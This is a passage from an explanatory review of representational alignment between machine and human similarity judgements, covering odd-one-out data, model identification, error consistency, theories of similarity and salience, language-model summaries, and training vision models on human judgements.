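Agreement with the majority leaves out much of how people judge. Given the word "cat", most people considered "meow" closer than "rat", but every pretrained model's representations placed "rat" closer. The representations also poorly predicted how divided people would be on a question (correlation below 0.4). In this study, representational alignment did not rise consistently with model size. This doesn't contradict the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns convergence among models as they become more capable, but larger models could become more like one another without becoming more like people.

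### The odd-one-out data

The main source of human similarity judgements for pictures is the set of 4.7 million odd-one-out trials that Mehta and Bonner used. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected the trials by showing people three photographs at a time, drawn from 1,854 photographs of everyday objects in a collection called THINGS. Researchers also use the trials to train models.

The task does not use numerical ratings, which different people would use differently. The third object also provides context for comparing the other two. A cat and a rabbit seem similar beside a hammer but less so beside a lion, where being a predator may become relevant. Because the trials use random combinations, each pair appears in many contexts over the experiment. There are over a billion possible combinations, so the 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of them. Most combinations in the data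 have only one person's answer.

A model answers by finding the most similar pair and choosing the remaining object. To turn similarities into probabilities, researchers use

$$P(a\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

$S_{bc}$ is the model's similarity between objects $b$ and $c$, and $T$ controls how random the choices are. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

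Disagreement among people limits how well a model can predict their answers. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, researchers asked 30 people to judge the same 1,000 combinations. Each person's answer matched the most common answer among the others 67.8% of the time, so a model that predicts two thirds of the human answers scores close to the best possible.

### Recovering a known model from its answers

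Models predict these data much better when researchers first fit a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and mix a model's features to match human choices. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether good predictions after this fitting show that a model represents objects as people do. They replaced the people with a model whose representations they knew. If the method works, that model should predict its own answers better than other models do.

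They used 20 vision models with varied designs and training, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's last representational layer to 4.5 million human answers.
2. They adjusted $T$ for each model so that its answers would be as variable as people's, using the 67.8% ceiling.
3. They chose one model to play the part of the human participants, and drew random answers from its predicted probabilities.
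4. They gave all 20 models these simulated answers and fitted a new transformation for each from scratch. The model that had produced the answers had to start again too.
5. They tested every model's predictions on answers about new pictures, and checked whether the true source had the highest accuracy.

They repeated this with each model as the source and with 30 random samples, which gave 600 simulated experiments for each amount of data.

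Picking a model at random would identify the source 5% of the time. The method succeeded less than 20% of the time with a few thousand simulated trials, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. A real experiment would probably do worse, because the simulation included the right model among the candidates and matched the assumptions of the analysis.

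In the kitchen example, suppose a person's choices follow system A, in which kind matters more than size. System C has the opposite geometry, so at first it predicts some choices wrongly. A linear transformation can enlarge C's differences of kind and shrink its differences of size until it matches A exactly. After fitting, A and C predict the person's choices equally well, so their scores don't show that only A had the right geometry before fitting.

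Real models differ in which features they contain and in how strongly they represent them, so fitting cannot make them all identical. Fitting also favours some models over others. The method repeatedly misidentified one version of CLIP as the source of answers that a different model had produced. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second on average when they were the true source. Models were harder to identify when fitting to human data had changed their geometry more, and when their transformed representations spread over more dimensions. Giving every model the same number of features did not improve identification.

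Researchers often need to know only what kind of model fits best, such as whether it learned from labels, from pictures alone or from pictures with text. In an expanded set of 30 models, Avitan and Golan identified the right type of training only 73.7% of the time with 4.2 million trials. They identified the specific model in this larger set about 70% of the time, so the exact rates depend on which models are compared.

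On the real human data, several fitted models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. These fits are useful for predicting choices, but as evidence about how people represent objects, they mainly show that the necessary information is available to a linear readout. Restricting the fit makes the right model easier to identify but lowers average accuracy. Avitan and Golan studied only this task, and they note that in a real experiment the human representation isn't among the candidates, so the method could fail even if it identified the right model in every simulation.

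### Agreement about categories and about individual items

Both the odd-one-out data and the usual picture sets mix very different categories, so a high similarity score can mainly reflect shared distinctions between categories. In the eight-item example, system X stores $(a,\ 0.3b)$, system Y stores $(a,\ 0.3c)$, and their CKA is 0.992. Suppose $a$ distinguishes dogs from cars, while $b$ and $c$ distinguish individuals within each category. Both systems then separate dogs from cars in the same way. If researchers compare only the four dogs, however, $a$ no longer varies and CKA falls to 0, because the similarities among dogs in one system are unrelated to those in the other.

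*Dogs aren’t Cars*, a study based on winning entries to a representational alignment challenge at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports this problem in real vision models. When the pictures span many categories, the categories dominate CKA, which then measures mainly whether two models can both do the task. The lowest-capacity models aligned most closely. The study attributes this to their lacking the capacity for distinctive representations, so that they rely on the category signal that any competent classifier produces. Comparing models on dog breeds alone revealed differences between architectures that the broader comparison had hidden.

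This complicates the Platonic account, in which alignment increases with capability. A high score across broad categories can come from shared competence at a simple level. Similarly, Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that monkey and human representations matched across the full set of pictures but not among the few human faces.

The same concern applies to human similarity judgements. If a category contains 5% of the objects, all three objects come from it in only about one random odd-one-out trial in 8,000, or about 590 of the 4.7 million answers. A model could therefore predict the answers well while capturing little of how people compare objects within that category. Mehta and Bonner found that their eight-class network matched people better than the 1,000-class one in every semantic category, including animals, food, tools and vehicles, but these scores also depend mainly on comparisons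 across categories.

### Shared mistakes

To compare two systems' individual errors, researchers often use error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the proportion of pictures that both systems get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the proportion expected if their errors were independent. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, error consistency is 0.5.

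Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used this measure to compare people with three families of vision models: convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP. The pictures came from 16 categories and were distorted in various ways, including noise, blur and reduced contrast. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two systems gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, and left out those that left people guessing.

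People's errors generally resembled other people's errors more than any model's, and no model came close to the human level of agreement overall. When pictures were moderately distorted, several models agreed with people about which wrong answer to give almost as much as people agreed with each other. But people still agreed with each other much more than with these models about which pictures were hard.

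The ranking of models also changed with difficulty. Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures. The order reversed under severe distortion, where the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise.

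Xu and colleagues suggest that texture may explain the reversal. In a mildly distorted picture, texture and shape still indicate the same answer, so a network that relies on texture can agree with people who rely on shape. Severe distortion removes the fine detail and reveals that the network and people use different features. Xu and colleagues didn't manipulate texture to test this explanation, and differences in training could also contribute.

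The study compared only outputs, so it doesn't test whether similar representations lead to similar errors. But it does make it harder to predict behavioural alignment from a single score. If one model's errors are more human-like than another's at one level of difficulty but less human-like at the next, no fixed ranking of the two models by representational alignment can correctly predict which is more human-like at both levels.

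### Images on which models agree and images on which brains agree

A score for a whole set of pictures also doesn't show which pictures produce the agreement. Saha and colleagues put every model's representations in one common space, which let them calculate how closely the models agreed about each picture. Convolutional networks, transformers, and models trained in different ways tended to agree on the same pictures, which were clear and typical examples of their category, and to disagree on cluttered or unusual ones. This pattern did not appear in untrained networks, so it depends on what models learn.

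More models gave the same label to pictures that they represented similarly. This supports inferring similar behaviour from similar representations for individual pictures, at least among networks trained to classify similar images. However, the agreement scores had no significant relationship with how easily people could recognise, name or remember a picture.

Saha and colleagues then applied the method to brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They treated each visual region of each person as a separate system and calculated which pictures produced similar responses across people. Early visual regions gave similar results to one another, as did later ones. But whether a picture produced similar responses across brains was largely unrelated to whether it did so across models, even for the later regions involved in recognising objects.

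The comparison includes only four people's brains, and fMRI noise would weaken any correlation with the models. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain the lack of correlation with the models, because scores from different brain regions did correlate with each other. But those regions belonged to the same four people, and anything that affected a person's attention to a picture could have affected several regions at once, which might account for some of the correlation between regions. If the result holds up, people's brains are no more likely to represent a picture alike when many models agree on it. Agreement among models would then be a poor guide to the pictures on which models can stand in for people.

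## Whether shared similarity means shared judgements of what matters

Alignment scores represent the similarity of two photographs as a single distance, for both models and people. But two suitcases can be alike in colour and unlike in weight, so judging their overall similarity requires deciding how much each feature counts. Salience is how much a feature counts. If similarity judgements reflect salience, two systems that agree about similarity might also agree about what matters. Philosophers and psychologists were debating what similarity judgements reflect long before the current work on representational alignment.

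### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until someone names the respect in which they are similar. Part of his argument relies on counting shared properties. If two things are similar to the extent that they share properties, and having a property just means belonging to some class of things, then every pair is equally similar, because in a world of $n$ things each pair belongs together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes. With only the four kitchen items, each pair shares four classes. The cherry and the melon share the class of just those two, the two classes that add either the teaspoon or the ladle, and the class of all four items. The cherry and the ladle also share four classes, so by this count the cherry is no more like the melon than like the ladle.

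Goodman argues that even if we count only the important properties, which would exclude most of these classes, such as "cherry or ladle", importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about its owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. Once someone has said that two bags have the same weight, it adds nothing to say that they are similar in that respect.

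The same problem affects prediction. Whatever happens next will resemble the past in some way, because some curve fits any set of past measurements together with any next point. Making a prediction therefore requires choosing which resemblance to rely on. Two systems may agree about the similarities within a sample and still rely on different resemblances when they predict a new item.

An alignment score is still meaningful despite this argument, because a measured geometry already has fixed weights. A high score against kitchen system A means agreement under roughly A's weights for kind and size, but doesn't show whether that agreement would hold under other weights.

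Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's critique seriously but think that psychologists can keep the concept of similarity. People agree fairly well when they rate similarity, and maps built from their ratings help predict how they categorize things. Most similarity judgements also combine many properties, so naming a single respect in which two things are alike doesn't explain them. If two snakes are alike in many ways and one is dangerous, it is reasonable to suspect that the other is too, but if they share only one property, you can infer little about one from the other.

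Their own proposal is that comparing two things systematically determines which respects count. In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. In 17 sets, drawing B was ambiguous. For example, it might have three prongs or four, depending on whether one counted a bump at the side. Some students saw B next to a drawing that clearly had three prongs, and others next to one that clearly had four. On average, about 16 of the 24 described B in the way that matched its neighbour, and about five described it in the opposite way. The effect was weaker but still present when students listed differences. Many said that B's fourth prong was warped, which assumes that it had four.

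So B had no fixed number of prongs until someone compared it with something else. RSA and CKA can't represent this because they assign each picture one list of numbers and then compare the lists. That suits a network that processes each picture separately, but when people compare pictures, the comparison helps determine how they represent each one.

### When the task or the other items change

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats an object as a set of features instead of a point in space. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of objects $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

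$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is. The first term counts the features that the objects share, and the other two subtract the features that only one of them has. The constants $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can vary with the task.

A single table of distances can't account for people's judgements of both similarity and difference. Tversky asked one group of people which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, but 70% of the second group chose the two Germanies as the more different pair. If both groups had compared the same two distances, the percentages would have added up to about 100. Across 20 such comparisons, the better-known pair's two percentages added up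 to 113.5 on average. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity than when judging difference, and that they know many shared and distinctive features of a well-known pair.

Tversky also distinguished two sources of salience. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light, stays fairly stable across contexts. Diagnosticity is how useful a feature is for sorting the items at hand. Being real doesn't help sort ordinary animals, but it does once the set includes centaurs and mermaids. Tversky therefore predicted that adding or replacing an item can change how similar the others are.

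To test this, Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Two groups of 35 saw lists that differed in one country:

| Third country on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

The explanation was that seeing Poland alongside Hungary drew people's attention to the division between communist and non-communist countries, so they grouped Austria with Sweden. Seeing Norway alongside Sweden drew their attention to geography, so they grouped Austria with Hungary.

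A simpler possible explanation for these figures is that Norway took votes from Sweden because the two are so alike. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, Sweden's share would have been 40% instead of 14%, and the difference between the two lists would have shrunk from 35 percentage points to nine, or about three people in a group of 35.

*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) tested this possibility in four studies with 855 people, using Tversky's countries and drawings of faces. People chose the most similar option and also ranked all three. If Norway only draws choices away from Sweden, it shouldn't affect whether people rank Sweden above Hungary. The choices shifted as Tversky had found, but by less, with a standardized effect of 0.23 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.43). The effect on rankings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.25). One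 of the four studies, of American online workers judging faces, still found a clear shift in the rankings.

So the best-known demonstration is weak evidence that one extra item changes similarity. The effect may occur only in some circumstances. *Diagnosticity* models similarity judgements with quantum probability theory and predicts that changing the items can make the effect disappear or reverse. It also reports an experiment that confirmed one of the model's key predictions.

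Other effects of context don't depend on this demonstration. Medin and colleagues describe a study by Lawrence Barsalou in which people found a snake and a raccoon much more similar when asked to think of them as pets than when given no context. They also describe an experiment on how young children generalize. An experimenter showed children an object and either asked them to find "another one" or called it a wug and asked them to find "another wug". The objects were the same in both conditions, but children who heard the noun relied more on shape, and less on size or texture, when choosing.

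### Attention weights

These effects seem to count against any account of similarity as distance. But a geometric account can handle many of them if the distances are allowed to change with the task. Robert Nosofsky developed such an account in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* (1986). Each item has fixed coordinates, and attention determines how much each dimension contributes to distance. For items whose dimensions people can attend to separately, a standard version of the model is

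$$d_{ij}=\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}|,\qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

$x_{im}$ is item $i$'s position on dimension $m$, and $w_m$ is the attention that dimension receives. The weights add up to 1, so attending more to one dimension means attending less to the others. Similarity $s_{ij}$ falls exponentially with distance, at a rate set by $c$. The probability of putting a new item in a category is the item's total similarity to the category's remembered members, divided by its total similarity to the remembered members of all categories.

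Suppose a probe lies at (0, 0), item A at (0.2, 1.0) and item B at (1.0, 0.2), and each item is the only member of its own category. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the distance from the probe to A is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36, and the distance to B is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The probabilities in the table assume $c = 5$.

| Weights | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability that the probe goes with A |
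|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 92% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 8% |

Reversing the weights assigns the probe to B, though no coordinate has changed. Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, describes attention as stretching and shrinking distances in psychological space. In the kitchen example, such attention could turn system A's layout, dominated by kind, into system C's, dominated by size.

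The evidence comes from giving people two tasks with the same items. In an identification task, people learn a separate name for each item, and their mistakes show which items they confuse. In a categorization task, they sort the items into groups. Nosofsky assumed that people use the same representation in both tasks, and found that similarities changed systematically between them because attention changed. Nosofsky's *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* used confusion errors to make one map of 16 items. A model using that map, with adjustable attention, accurately predicted performance in four categorization tasks.

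Adjustable weights make a model easier to fit, so good fits alone don't prove that people redistribute their attention. A stricter hypothesis is that people distribute their attention in the way that best suits the categories they are learning, which limits the weights the model can use. Nosofsky found some support for this hypothesis.

If the account is right, the RSA score can depend on whether researchers measure similarity before or after attention. Suppose two people share the coordinates in the example, but one attends mainly to the first dimension and the other mainly to the second. Before attention, their distances are identical and the RSA score is 1. After attention, the distances for probe–A, probe–B and A–B are 0.36, 0.84 and 0.80 for one person and 0.84, 0.36 and 0.80 for the other, which gives a Pearson RSA score of −0.62.

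Comparisons between models and people often mix the two stages. People weigh the features before they judge similarity, whereas a network's hidden layer usually comes before the computation that uses it. A poor match could therefore come from differences in feature weighting alone, as it does for kitchen systems A and C.

### Default weights and what they leave out

Human similarity judgements are more useful here than Goodman's argument implies, because they already reflect how people weight features. In an odd-one-out trial, people must decide for themselves whether, for example, being an animal counts for more than being small enough to carry. Over millions of random trios, the effects of which objects appear together should largely average out, leaving something like a set of default weights. On this view, a model that matches the judgements has learned both which features exist and which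 ones people treat as important when they have no special purpose.

This reply seems right but incomplete. It explains why matching human judgements is better evidence of shared salience than matching, for example, another network trained on the same pictures. But people don't use the same defaults for every purpose. Medin and colleagues point out that forming the past tense of an unfamiliar verb depends on which verbs sound similar, while explaining how one word brings another to mind depends on which words have similar meanings. Defaults also change with expertise. In a study they describe, novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts grouped them by the underlying principles. A model that matched the average novice would have learned the wrong defaults for judging which problems call for the same solution.

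Even if a person and a model weight dimensions the same way by default, they may change those weights differently when given a new goal. Suppose both have the coordinates in Nosofsky's example and give the two dimensions equal weight. Their distances are identical, so every alignment score is perfect. If they then have to decide which item is safe to eat, and the person shifts to weights of 0.8 and 0.2 while the model shifts to 0.2 and 0.8, they will usually choose different items. The default weights they share don't show how either would respond to the new goal. The goal might also require a feature that hardly affects the default distances, and a model could lack that feature without its score falling much.

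In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) studied how much fixed similarities leave out when a context is present. They used data from an experiment in which people saw nine photographs in a grid and chose the two most similar to the one in the centre. They turned each answer into six odd-one-out questions, with the central photograph as the context. Each question contained the two chosen photographs and one of the six unchosen ones, which counted as the odd one out.

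In one example, the three photographs show a horse and cart, a dog and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities pairs the cart with the canoe, presumably because both are vehicles, and rejects the dog. With a deer as the context, people reject the canoe, which leaves the two photographs that contain animals. To let a model do the same, Born and colleagues calculate the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

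$$s_{ij|c}=\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the model's adjusted representation of photograph $i$, and a small network calculates the matrix $A_c$ from the context photograph. If $A_c$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary similarity. If it has different values along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, those values act much like Nosofsky's attention weights. The full matrix can also stretch the space along directions that mix several dimensions. Born and colleagues note that human attention appears to be more restricted.

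They tested three vision models, each in its original form and in a version that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to match human similarity judgements. These are the accuracies of the fine-tuned versions on held-out questions, where guessing would give 0.33:

| Fine-tuned model | As supplied | With a new fixed transformation | With similarity that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
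| SigLIP | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| ViT | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

Fitting a better fixed transformation to the new task helped only slightly. Taking the context into account added about nine percentage points in every case, even though the models already matched people's default judgements better than their original versions did.

The size of that gain partly reflects how the questions were made. The correct answer is always a photograph that the person thought less similar to the central one, and only the context-sensitive model receives the central photograph, so the other models lack the information that determined the person's choice. A model could use the central photograph while keeping all its distances fixed, by rejecting whichever of the three photographs lies farthest from the central one. That would probably give the right answer for the deer, since a canoe is less like a deer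 than a dog or a horse is. Born and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a model. They acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen photographs are more similar to each other than to the rejected one, which the original task didn't require.

The result therefore shows that people's choices depend heavily on a context that default similarities ignore, but it does not show that people reweight features as the model does. Only one person answered each question, so some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement among people. Born and colleagues list goals and recent experience as other influences that future models should include. A person's reason for making a comparison may alter the weights more than a photograph does, but it is harder to supply to a model.

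### What language models keep in a summary

Salience can be measured directly by looking at what a system keeps when it can't keep everything. Trienes and colleagues (2025) did this in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* by asking 13 language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, to summarize texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. As the limit shrinks, a model should drop the least important information first.

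The four types of text were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. For each type, the researchers used GPT-4o to generate questions that such summaries tend to answer, such as what treatment a trial tested, then grouped those with the same meaning, which left between 10 and 21 questions per type. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into single claims. A question's score is the proportion of claims in its answer that the summary supports. The researchers averaged these scores over the texts to rank the questions for each model and summary length.

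The rankings make sense. In the medical data, the condition being treated appears even in 10-word summaries, while details of the study design and statistical significance appear mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Models also keep less common information. Only 26% of the abstracts mention adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts include them fairly consistently.

Each model also gives nearly the same ranking every time, with an average correlation of 0.98 between its rankings across five runs. But summaries made by selecting text at random reached 0.92. Averaging over many documents makes almost any procedure look consistent, especially if some questions have answers that take up more of the text. Better evidence comes from a stricter comparison of individual claims, where a model's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was about 0.80 for the medical abstracts and 0.75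 for the other texts.

To compare the models with people, Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate how important each question was for a summary, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three physicians rated the medical questions, and five people with relevant training rated each of the other sets. The models' choices in 200-word summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.24 on average. The models also rated the questions themselves, under instructions much like the experts'. The table gives average rank correlations:

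| Type of text | Experts with one another | Models' summaries with experts | Random selections with experts | GPT-4o's ratings with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The 0.24 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the experts' agreement with one another, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In astrophysics, a model's summaries matched an individual expert slightly better than another expert did. For related-work sections, the difference was small. Where people barely agree on what is important, a model's low agreement with them is weak evidence that it missed a shared human judgement.

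However, a model could agree with the experts more than they agree with each other. If the experts share one ranking and each departs from it at random, a model that had learned the shared ranking perfectly would correlate with each expert at the square root of the correlation between experts. This would be 0.40 for astrophysics and 0.68 for the medical abstracts. The models' summaries fall below this level everywhere, though the estimates are rough because there were only three to five raters and few questions. Agreement varied especially widely among the astrophysicists, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across pairs.

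The gap is clearest in the medical abstracts, where experts agreed moderately and the average model did no better than random selection. All three physicians gave statistical results the highest rating, but these scored only 2.5 in the summaries after conversion to the same five-point scale. A study's implications and recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries, but the physicians gave them an average of 2, and one explained that drawing implications is the reader's job. Part of the gap may come from the summary length, since cutting abstracts that averaged 290 words to 200 leaves out little. But Trienes and colleagues found similar correlations for medical texts at the shorter summary lengths.

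The average for the meeting transcripts understates how well some models did. Four models (Mixtral, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o-mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.59, nearly as high as the experts' agreement with one another. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might well do better.

The last column of the table shows that when GPT-4o rated the questions, it agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with one another on all four types of text. Its judgement of what mattered was therefore quite human-like, even though models' summaries often followed different priorities. Across all the models, the correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries was only 0.33, and GPT-4o's was 0.50. Trienes and colleagues conclude that asking a model what is important doesn't reliably reveal what it will keep in a summary.

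People may be similarly inconsistent. The experts rated questions but wrote no summaries, and Trienes and colleagues caution that the ratings may not reflect how people actually write. So some of the difference between models and experts could be a difference between judging importance and acting on it. Settling this would require the experts to write summaries too.

The study didn't measure the geometry of any representation, so it doesn't by itself show that similar representations can accompany different judgements of what matters. The models may arrange this information much as the experts do but select from it differently, or they may arrange it differently. The gap between a model's ratings and its summaries is suggestive, because the same network produced both. But the model received different instructions and text for each task, so its internal states would have differed too.

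### Which parts of a picture matter

Researchers can compare which parts of an image matter to a person and to a network. People can mark or uncover the parts of a photograph that help them recognise the object. For a network, researchers can calculate how much a small change to each pixel would alter its score for the chosen category. Each method gives an importance map, and the correlation between the two maps measures how far the person and the network rely on the same places.

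In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared such maps for 84 networks trained on ImageNet. They found that more accurate networks relied on parts of the picture that were less like the parts people used. The networks are several years old, and this pattern may not hold for current vision models. Fel and colleagues compared the maps with accuracy, not with representational geometry, so their finding doesn't show whether networks with more human-like geometry have more human-like maps.

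Representational similarity does not guarantee shared salience, because two networks with identical hidden layers can use different features from those layers to produce their outputs. Suppose one network uses a feature that depends only on the left half of the image, and the other uses a feature that depends only on the right half. If each network's saliency map is uniform over the half that network uses and zero elsewhere, the correlation between the maps is −1, even though the CKA between the hidden layers is 1.

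The networks that Dujmović and colleagues trained to rely on a marker pixel come close to this in practice. Removing part of a picture is another way to measure that part's importance, and for these networks a single pixel mattered more than the whole animal or vehicle. The pixel made no difference to the ordinary classifier whose geometry they matched. This is stronger evidence than the summaries provide that two systems can have similar geometry but different salience, because the researchers measured both in the same networks. However, these networks were built to differ.

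Importance maps are limited too, because they show which parts of an image a system uses but not which features of those parts. A person might recognise a cat by the outline of its ear and a network by the texture of the fur on the same ear, yet their maps would agree closely. To detect the difference, one would have to change outline and texture independently, for example by keeping the cat's outline but giving it an elephant's skin, and see which change altered the person's answer and which altered the network's.

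## What happens when representations are made more human-like

Most of the studies so far compare existing systems. A model with more human-like representations than another usually also differs from it in size, design and training data. Any of these could explain a difference in behaviour. Changing one model's representations and then measuring what else changes rules out many of these explanations, so it gives better evidence about generalization.

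Generalizing accurately is different from generalizing as people do. Suppose a researcher shows a model one photograph of a lizard, labelled "animal", and asks which other photographs show animals. The model generalizes accurately if it picks out the animals, and it generalizes as people do if it is also uncertain about the same photographs as people and makes the same mistakes. Most experiments of this kind measure accuracy, which can improve without the model's errors becoming more human-like.

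### How the training works

The simplest method, which Avitan and Golan used, is to leave the network unchanged and fit a linear transformation of its representations to people's odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 objects. An unconstrained transformation may fit these objects but destroy finer distinctions the network learned from millions of other pictures. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that naive transformations make models worse at other tasks, and that a 2023 method called gLocal avoids this by also preserving each picture's close neighbours.

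Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, limit the movement with a penalty. The preprint of their study, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), gives the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(W,b)+\lambda\,\|W-\bar{w}I\|_F^2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from people's. In the second, $W$ is the matrix that transforms the representations, $\bar{w}$ is the average of its diagonal entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Enlarging the whole layout evenly adds no penalty. Turning kitchen system C into system A means multiplying kind by 2.4 and size by 0.42, which adds a penalty of about $1.97\lambda$. With a large $\lambda$, the fit would therefore stop partway between C and A.

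They use the transformed model to teach other models, a procedure they call AligNet:

1. They fit the transformation to a teacher, a large version of SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. Its accuracy on the odd-one-out trials rises from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the noise ceiling is 66.7%.
2. They sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's transformed representations.
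3. They draw ten million trios, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and calculate the probability that the teacher would pick each photograph as the odd one out.
4. They fine-tune a student model until its own similarities give nearly the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their starting values.

The teacher model, not people, judged the ten million trios. The students therefore learn what the teacher learned from people's choices, but also whatever else it had learned, so a student's improvement may not come from the human data at all.

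### Agreement with people

To test the students on new people and new pictures, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from 473 participants. Coarse trios showed three different categories, fine trios showed three pictures from one category, and boundary trios showed two from one category and one from another. A control group of students learned from the same teacher without the human-fitted transformation. The table averages the percentages that Muttenthaler and colleagues report for seven student models, where guessing would give 33%:

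| Trios | Original models | Taught without human data | Taught with human data | One person compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,854 objects | 41.5 | 48.2 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Coarse | 44.5 | 54.7 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 51.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 86.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 89.2 |

The human data account for a little over half of the total gain on coarse trios and about a third on fine ones. The students could beat the human figure on coarse trios because a model that has learned the majority view can match it more often than one person does.

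The students also became uncertain about the same trios as people. On coarse trios, the original models' uncertainty barely correlated with how long people took to answer (−0.01 to 0.18). After training, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. The training data contained no response times, so this is good evidence that the models learned more than the preferred answers.

In another experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues isolated the effect of the human data by comparing a student model taught with it to one taught without it. They selected 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, whose similarity scores differed most between the two models, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the first model's scores and at −0.12 with the second's. They told the raters to ignore superficial visual features, which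 probably favoured the first model, since the second seemed to separate pictures by features such as colour and style.

All these tests concern similarity, which the training was meant to change. They show that changing representations can change behaviour, at least where the behaviour depends directly on distances between representations.

### Accuracy on new tasks

To measure generalization, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations. In the hardest test, the classifier saw one labelled photograph per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2, a model trained only on images, became 2.7 times as accurate on pet breeds. The models also improved on the BREEDS benchmarks, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural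 photographs that models often misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained little on the robustness tests and lost accuracy on some of them, so the method may help the best current models less.

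With one labelled example per class, the control students, which were taught without human data, gained nearly as much accuracy as those taught with it. The human data improved accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the improvements were small, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the few-shot gains largely to the teacher and the method of teaching. The human data mattered much less for one-shot accuracy than for agreement with people, which is not what one would expect if human-like geometry were the main cause of better one-shot learning.

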